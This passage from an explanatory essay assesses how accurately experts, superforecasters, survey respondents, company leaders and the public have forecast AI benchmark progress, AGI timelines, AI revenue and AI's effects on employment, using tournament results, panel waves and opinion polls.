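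The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models posed. The median chance was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, went unresolved because OpenAI removed that category. Many people correctly argued that a model would struggle to invent truly new biological threats, but they underestimated how soon one would earn the higher rating the other way, by giving real help to someone with basic training.

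Three questions are too few to measure forecasting skill, and the answers depended on decisions inside one company. Still, the errors on revenue and public concern are large enough that it is worth asking why the same respondents did so much better on benchmarks.

### Why a skewed sample can still forecast well

A skewed sample makes a forecast worse only if the skew is related to the answers. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate over one year. Those who expected it later scored 0.07 points better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so a gap that small could easily be chance. Recruiting more people who expected HLMI later would therefore probably not have improved the benchmark results much.

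Benchmark questions also suit people who follow AI closely. Respondents saw the latest score, forecast one year ahead, and could extend the trend in past scores. A newsletter about AI attracts people who know which benchmarks companies are working on, so the selection that skewed their timelines also brought in relevant knowledge.

That knowledge is less useful for predicting what the public will worry about. People who spend their days reading about AI may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, which fits the forecast for public concern. It doesn't explain the revenue error, because participants who were too excited about AI would have forecast too much revenue, and they forecast far too little. Better explanations are the old starting figure, the short history of AI sales, and people's reluctance to forecast growth of almost five times in a year.

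The 80% ranges followed a similar pattern. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the expected share. For revenue and public concern together, 65% did. The benchmark figure is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it looks, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. It therefore rests on only five results, which rose together as the same models improved. About a third to two-fifths of the people answering each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

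Forecasts in another online survey were worse. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, asked readers of his website to forecast AI progress with 90% ranges. Well-calibrated ranges would have missed the answer to about one question in ten, but the readers' ranges were far too narrow and missed more often.

Metaculus users, who also choose whether to take part, have a longer record. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based only on how often something has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander, who reports these figures, notes that the AI questions may just have been harder.

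The AI Digest has since opened a 2026 edition of its survey. Its results should show whether the benchmark forecasts hold up in a year when progress was faster, but even perfectly accurate forecasts would not settle when HLMI will arrive. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, have disagreed by decades about when AGI will arrive, mainly because they differ on how much benchmarks reveal about it. Two people can make the same correct forecast of next year's FrontierMath score and still expect AGI to arrive twenty years apart.

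## Do experts forecast AI better than the public?

Separate polls can't show whether experts forecast AI better than other people, because the polls differ in their questions and timing. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked several groups the same questions in two projects, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

Both projects compared domain experts, superforecasters and members of the public. A domain expert works on the subject of the question, so a climate scientist counts as one for carbon capture but not for AI. Superforecasters do not need to know the subject, and they built their records mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. LEAP's superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or qualified through the website Good Judgment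 Open, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

People often compare these groups with the leaders of AI companies, but nobody has asked those leaders the same questions. The leaders make their predictions in interviews and essays, and choose what to predict.

The idea that forecasting skill differs from expertise owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed so fundamentally about how the Cold War was going that it was unclear what made them experts.

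### The 2022 tournament

The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for about four months in 2022. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, revised their forecasts, and could win prizes for good explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the groups scored.

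Superforecasters and domain experts tied in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. A separate sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the 3rd percentile.

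Experts and superforecasters did differ on the AI questions. Three were about language models' benchmark scores, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
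| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

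The experts' probabilities were typically about three times as high as the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 that experts understood AI better. But improvements in the same kind of language model drove all four, so the evidence is probably much closer to 3 to 1. The number of AI experts was also small, with five answering one question about AI timelines and nine answering another (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

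### Why the groups tied overall

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, which offset their advantage on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

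So in both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. One explanation is that AI experts understood their subject better than climate experts understood theirs. A simpler one is that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, as the Japanese surveys also suggest, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right. That would take AI questions on which progress was slower than most people expected.

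### Did the group beat its members?

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. In a normal distribution, that is equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th, so taking the median helped much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters would have.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

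The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. If a tournament asks about 20 unlikely events and none happens, someone who answers 0% each time gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who answers 5% gets 0.0025. If one happens, the scores are 0.05 and 0.0475, so the 5% forecaster does better. A short tournament with few surprises therefore makes the "no change" rule look better than it is. That rule would have put the chance of an olympiad gold at 0%.

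Averaging could not correct the forecasts about AI. Experts gave the olympiad result an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so any average of the two lies between those numbers.

### Dates that nobody can score yet

The tournament's forecasters also predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Hadshar places this definition between Metaculus's definitions of weakly general AI and general AI. The site's users most recently gave medians of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI.

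If the Metaculus dates are even roughly right, both groups' forecasts were at least 15 years too late. The superforecasters would also have been badly overconfident, because their 90% range began in 2035, while the experts' began in 2029.

By the end of the tournament, discussion had narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates by 38% and widened that of the AI experts' dates by 35%. The superforecasters had come to agree more closely on a date that now looks very late, much as the Zurich students came to agree more without becoming much more accurate.

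Accuracy on the short-range questions does not settle such disagreements. The institute divided the participants into quarters by how well they had forecast the next three years, then compared their estimates of long-term risks by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

A more direct test comes in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he has, the ratio of 9 to 1 will be stronger evidence for the experts than any single row in the table above.

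### How LEAP works

LEAP puts a new set of questions, called a wave, to its panel about once a month and plans to continue until 2028. *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but they may still know more about forecasting than people of the same age and education who have never taken part in such a study.

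Outsiders can check the outcomes of most of LEAP's questions. A few, including the scenario question whose wording caused a dispute, depend on a later vote by the panel.

An expert's field made little difference to their forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts.

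The public usually expected less from AI than experts did. For instance, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have nearly solved the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. AI systems reached 94% on it in September 2026, so the experts were less wrong than the public, though more than three-quarters of them underestimated the pace of progress.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

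In the November and December 2025 survey wave, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

That was five years early, but a reader of the report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so the record rose by four problems compared with any one of them, or by two compared with all four combined. Although the forecast was much too low, each problem on a set this small is worth almost seven percentage points, so a single good model can make a five-year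 forecast look absurd.

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the medians.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
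|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI do tasks of eight hours or more? | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| What will be the longest time horizon by the end of 2026? | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. For the experts and superforecasters to be right, the record could grow only another 10% to 13% in almost eight months.

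The experts' two answers also don't match well. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the record would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters' answers imply a similar date, but they said 2028. The public's answers imply the end of 2027, but they said 2037.

These are medians of different questions, so no single panellist may have held both views. Some might also have expected progress to slow, or METR to run short of long tasks to test with. But the ten-year gap between the public's answer and the trend implied by their own short-range forecast more likely arose because people chose a year that felt right for a difficult achievement. Alexander suspected the same of the researchers in ESPAI.

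Experts and superforecasters differed little on AGI. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

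The experts' overall median date for AGI is about 2057. They gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but those figures assume that the panel will agree this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is halfway between the experts' two figures.

### How far panellists moved in nine months

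Wave 8 repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, the technology of a century, and agriculture is at level 9, the technology of a millennium. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

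Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

Individual forecasts moved more than the averages did. In months when AI kept beating the panel's expectations, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. A poll that interviewed new people each time would have shown only the small net rise.

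Superforecasters may have moved further because they are better at changing their minds, or because their earlier forecasts were further off. They were already updating toward the experts, which is some evidence that the experts had been nearer the truth, but the evidence is mild because nobody will know the right level until 2040.

The next two waves covered other subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Wave 10, in June and July, covered health, wealth and happiness. Its report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, gives most of its forecasts separately for slow and rapid AI progress, and the panel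 was not asked again which is more likely. Wave 8 is therefore still the better guide to when the panel expects AGI.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that most leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

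| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, more than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

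Todd sits on the LEAP panel, so he was assessing his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and his finding that "almost everyone was too slow" fits his 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he reports his own errors plainly. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, and both of the formal LEAP forecasts that fell outside his stated range were much too low.

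The number of independent results matters more than who scored them. If each of the four outcomes in the table had an even chance of landing above the typical forecast, and the outcomes were independent, all four would do so one time in 16. If all four depended entirely on how good the next models were, they would do so half the time. The true chance is probably closer to half, because better models raise mathematics scores, coding scores, time horizons and sales together.

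Fast progress also favors forecasters who always predict fast growth, regardless of skill. If three people predict every year that a quantity will double, triple or quadruple, whatever the evidence, the one who always says "quadruple" will win in a year when it grows by a factor of 4.5 and come last in a year when it doubles. A ranking from a single fast period therefore can't show who would notice a slowdown. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that he often guessed halfway between it and the slower one. That was reasonable, but forecasts that followed the faster trend did better.

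Todd also describes a mistake that expertise should help to prevent, which is to expect steady gains when a benchmark score is growing exponentially. Scores that start low often grow this way. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects it to gain two points a year forecasts 10% three years later, whereas someone who expects it to keep doubling forecasts 32%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but until then the forecast that looks more cautious is less accurate.

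His ranking of superforecasters may already be out of date. By Wave 8, superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and AGI three years sooner.

### Are company leaders only slightly too fast?

Todd's rule of thumb is that events company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. If he is right, company leaders forecast better than any group on the panel, so his claim deserves closer scrutiny than the rest of the scorecard.

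Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false when the six months were up. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by the anonymous tracker AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five forecasts by September and counted one as correct, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

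The tracker and Todd may not disagree as much as they seem to. The tracker would count a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd would call it a near miss. The tracker also deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Five results would be too few to draw firm conclusions from anyway, and a forecast such as Musk's is so vague that two fair judges could score it differently.

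Company leaders know things that others don't, because they see unreleased models and decide when to release them. They also gain from sounding optimistic to investors and recruits, as the makers of cultured meat did. Their foresight will soon face a clearer test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official expectation, from March 2025, that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

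Scenario writers also tend to predict developments too early. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. But the scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

### When expertise helps, and when forecasting skill does

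Knowing about AI has helped people most in forecasting what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. The people who answered the AI Digest's survey, most of whom had some experience in the field, made forecasts that were close to the actual results on several benchmarks for 2025.

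Experts' advantage shrinks as questions move away from the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's essay predicting how AI would develop over the following years. Most of the essay's technical predictions held up, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that people in the field did well by extending steady trends even when the result sounded like science fiction, and that this method often fails for politics.

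An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research publishing, and to a lesser extent economic indicators. Raising every AI forecast in response to the benchmark results would have made many of the non-benchmark forecasts worse.

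General forecasting skill should help more where many similar events have happened before, and forecasting platforms do well on such questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts that found forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. AI has few comparable past cases, and superforecasters' habit of expecting things to continue much as before led to large errors on the olympiad question.

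In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat the best human forecasters, a question on which superforecasters were themselves the domain experts. They gave the earliest median of any group, 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that news of AI benchmark results tends to leave out nuance. But de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters equalled or beat the top humans on traditional questions. The domain experts had again made the earliest forecast, but AI again progressed faster than they expected.

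Neither project found a kind of question about AI on which the public did best. A representative sample might well be better at predicting what the public will worry about, which the AI Digest's well-informed participants got wrong, but nobody seems to have tested this.

In Wave 9, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models.

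## What can polls tell us about AI and job loss?

In *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, Smith, Anderson and Rainie (2014) asked technology experts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. That date has passed, so we should now be able to tell which side was right.

The researchers, from the Pew Research Center and Elon University, had invited more than 12,000 people, drawn from experts in earlier rounds of the study, mailing lists for people who study the internet, and Pew's own mailing list. The exercise was close to a straw poll, though its participants knew more than most. Pew called it a canvassing because people chose whether to take part, and warned that it did not represent any wider group.

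### A 2014 question that nobody can settle

The United States had roughly 20 million more payroll jobs in 2025 than when the canvass closed in January 2014, and unemployment had fallen from above 6% to between 4% and 5%. These figures are consistent with the 52%'s forecast but don't confirm it, because the question was about jobs that AI and robots displaced or created, which employment totals don't show.

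If AI and robots displaced three million jobs and created two million while the rest of the economy added 21 million, "yes" would be correct. If they displaced two million and created three million while the rest of the economy added 19 million, "no" would be correct. Total employment would rise by 20 million in both cases. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many jobs there would have been without AI and robots.

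The question was also vague. If a factory owner grows rich from robots and spends the money in restaurants, it isn't clear whether the new waiters' jobs count as created by robots. The question didn't specify a country or whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of the year.

We would have learned little about the experts' skill even if the outcome had been clear. Treated as a probability, the 48% has a Brier score of 0.23 if the answer is no and 0.27 if it is yes, close to the 0.25 that a guess of 50% gets either way.

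The vote also put people with opposite views of AI on the same side. Some of the 52% thought AI would take over many jobs but people would invent new ones. Others thought AI would not improve enough to matter. David Clark of MIT, for instance, did not expect autonomous devices to be truly autonomous within 12 years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers within that time, so we can partly check Clark's reason, even though we can't check the vote.

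### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these problems by asking mainly about numbers that government statisticians publish. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI professionals (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour. Even so, only 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished it.

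The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those on the researchers' full list, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent. This changed most results little but had a larger effect on long-range forecasts of how many people will be in the workforce.

The main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The researchers also asked what would happen under "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives each group's median forecast.

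| Forecast | Economists | AI professionals | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Annual economic growth around 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual economic growth around 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

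Economists expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. For people aged 20 to 24, they expected 9.5%, or 11% with rapid progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists' combined forecasts for 2030 had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so even the bottom of Amodei's range was about two standard deviations above their median.

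Participation includes people who are looking for work, so we also need the unemployment rate to estimate how many people will have jobs. In January 2025, about 60% of adults were employed (62.6% × 0.96). The economists' forecasts imply 58% in 2030, or just under 56% if AI progress is rapid. In a country with about 270 million adults, that difference is roughly six million fewer people employed.

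The study's most quotable figure is that rapid progress would mean about ten million fewer jobs by 2050. Karger and colleagues calculated it by comparing participation in the rapid scenario (55.0%) with participation in a slow one (59.2%). The gap of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they rounded down. But economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average. Their overall forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, which is 0.9 points below the slow scenario, or about 2.4 million people.

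AI's share of the decline is also uncertain. The researchers attributed the fall in the slow scenario to an ageing population and other trends unrelated to AI. But the Congressional Budget Office, which also allows for ageing, forecasts participation of 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost three percentage points above the economists' slow scenario. The economists may have included some job losses from AI even in that scenario, or been more pessimistic than the office about something else. If AI explains part of the slow scenario's decline, the estimate of ten million is too low.

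### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Two economists may forecast different employment levels because they expect AI to progress differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues used economists' answers for each scenario to separate these explanations. They also separated disagreement between economists from each economist's own uncertainty.

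| Source of the variation in economists' forecasts | Growth in 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about what a given level of AI will do | 78.7% | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what a given level of AI will do | 16.1% | 15.3% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

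Disagreement about AI progress explains little of the variation in the economists' forecasts because they thought the scenarios would have similar effects. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But on average they expected participation in 2030 to be only about two points lower if progress is rapid. If two economists agree on that effect, but one gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance and the other 20%, their forecasts differ by less than 0.3 points. The standard deviation of all the economists' forecasts was about four points.

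So good news about AI's abilities should not change these economists' job forecasts much. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and kept their other beliefs, their forecast for participation in 2050 would fall by about 1.4 points, or nearly four million people. They expected delays mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity.

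The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that people disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly because they disagree about AI. Both findings could be right for different groups. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI's capabilities, so one economist may imagine AI that barely meets the description and another something far more capable. The analysis counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because the written explanations described fairly similar kinds of AI. They accept that their sample may have missed people who expect the most extreme progress, so a dispute between an economist and the head of an AI company could still be mostly about AI.

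The survey interface prominently displayed historical data, which may have kept forecasts close to past values. Forecasters also have no track record of predicting the effects of AI this capable. The earlier finding that most people underestimated AI's benchmark scores and revenue doesn't show that economists have underestimated job losses.

### Jobs in general and my own job

Headlines about AI and work often merge four questions:

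- Will AI reduce the number of jobs in the country?
- Will AI take my job?
- Has AI already taken my job?
- Does my employer plan to cut jobs because of AI?

People answer questions about jobs in general very differently from questions about their own jobs. The main recent polls on jobs in general are Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a Pew survey described in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and a March survey by Quinnipiac University (2026). Quinnipiac also asked people about their own jobs, as Government Technology reports in *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) gives Gallup's latest figures on the same subject.

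| Question | Pollster | Earlier result | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years? | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Will AI lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | Pew | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Will AI reduce job opportunities? | Quinnipiac | 56% (2025) | 70% |
| Do you fear AI will make your own job obsolete? | Quinnipiac | 21% (2025) | 30% |
| Do you worry that technology will make your own job obsolete? | Gallup | 20% (2025) | 27% |

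People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and not worry much about their own without being inconsistent. If every worker thought AI would eliminate one job in ten, all of them would expect fewer jobs, but each could put the risk to their own job at only 10%.

These polls don't show how many jobs people expect to disappear. Someone who expects 100,000 fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects 50 million fewer. Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of the public for numbers, and that group forecast labor force participation of 62.0% in 2030, one percentage point higher than economists did. Participation is not the same as employment, but the forecast suggests that many people who say "fewer jobs" don't mean mass unemployment.

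Pollsters could better estimate total job losses by asking each worker for a probability. If the 27% who worry gave their own job a 20% chance of disappearing within five years, and everyone else gave a 3% chance, the average would be 0.27 × 20% + 0.73 × 3% = 7.6%. Workers as a whole would then expect about one in 13 of them to lose a job this way. Employment would fall by less than that, because many would find other work. US employers lay off more than a million people in a typical month, and most of them are not out of work for long.

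Questions about whether workers are worried and whether they think job loss is likely also get different answers. In a 2025 Gallup survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), half of employees said it was "not at all likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years, and few thought it very or somewhat likely. Gallup's question about worry refers to the "near future" and sets no date. In the Gallup (2023) version, 22% of 491 workers said they were worried. With samples that small, two results can differ by about five points by chance. The change from 22% in 2023 to 20% in 2025 may be noise, but if the later samples were of similar size, the rise to 27% probably is not.

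Some reports confuse the two questions. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reported that about 70% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs. That is more than double the share in either poll about people's own jobs, and close to the share who expect fewer jobs in general. The chart refers to AI replacing "workers", so respondents may have been thinking of other people. The poll also sampled registered voters, many of whom are retired and have no job to lose.

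Answer options matter too, as they did for AI timelines. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 7% expected it to increase the number, and 12% expected no effect. The other 18% gave none of these answers. In May, CBS News asked nearly the same question, also through YouGov, and 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect, which adds up to 100%. The share expecting more jobs was two and a half times as large as in February, while the share expecting fewer hardly differed. The more likely explanation is that unsure people chose an increase or no effect when they had no other way to respond, though opinion may have shifted in the three months between the polls.

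Americans distinguish AI's effect on the economy from its effect on jobs, much as the economists did in the rapid scenario. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. Americans also see AI's effect on the country differently from its effect on themselves. In April, 56% of voters told Fox News that AI mostly hurts job creation and 21% that it helps (Balara, 2026). When the question was about their own lives, the split was 30% to 26%.

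### What the employment data show

Karger and colleagues review the main studies of what AI had done to employment by early 2026. The best-known is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI, and little effect on older workers. The decline is measured against other workers, so part of it could come from faster job growth among those workers.

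Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline for young workers in Denmark. If AI were the cause, we would expect the decline to be concentrated in firms that had adopted generative AI, but it was not. Weaker demand, for example, could also have reduced hiring. In the wider economy, one study found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest since late 2022, though wages there had not fallen. Another found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable.

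A large effect on young workers can be almost invisible in national figures. Suppose 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs, and a quarter of them work in the most exposed occupations. If employment among those 3 million fell by 13%, 390,000 jobs would disappear, or about a quarter of one percent of all US jobs. So economists could be right that unemployment will barely change even if graduates are right that first jobs have become harder to find.

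In May 2026, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quoted an article reporting that most economists still saw little evidence of disruption from AI but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon. The studies above mostly measure the effects of older AI systems, which were much less able to do a full day's work on their own than those available at the end of 2026.

Public fear of AI job loss only partly matches the data. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI would reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. That fits the evidence on young workers, and McClain and Park found a similar rise among adults under 30, from 61% to 73% in two years. But in Gallup's polling the share also rose from 75% to 84% among people aged 45 to 59, a group in which researchers had found little effect. These older respondents' answers probably reflect news about AI, or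 worry about the future, more than jobs they have seen disappear.

### What workers and employers can report

Workers can reliably report their own use of AI. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) summarises a 2026 Gallup report based on a survey of 23,717 US employees. Half used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 46% a quarter earlier, while 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% daily.

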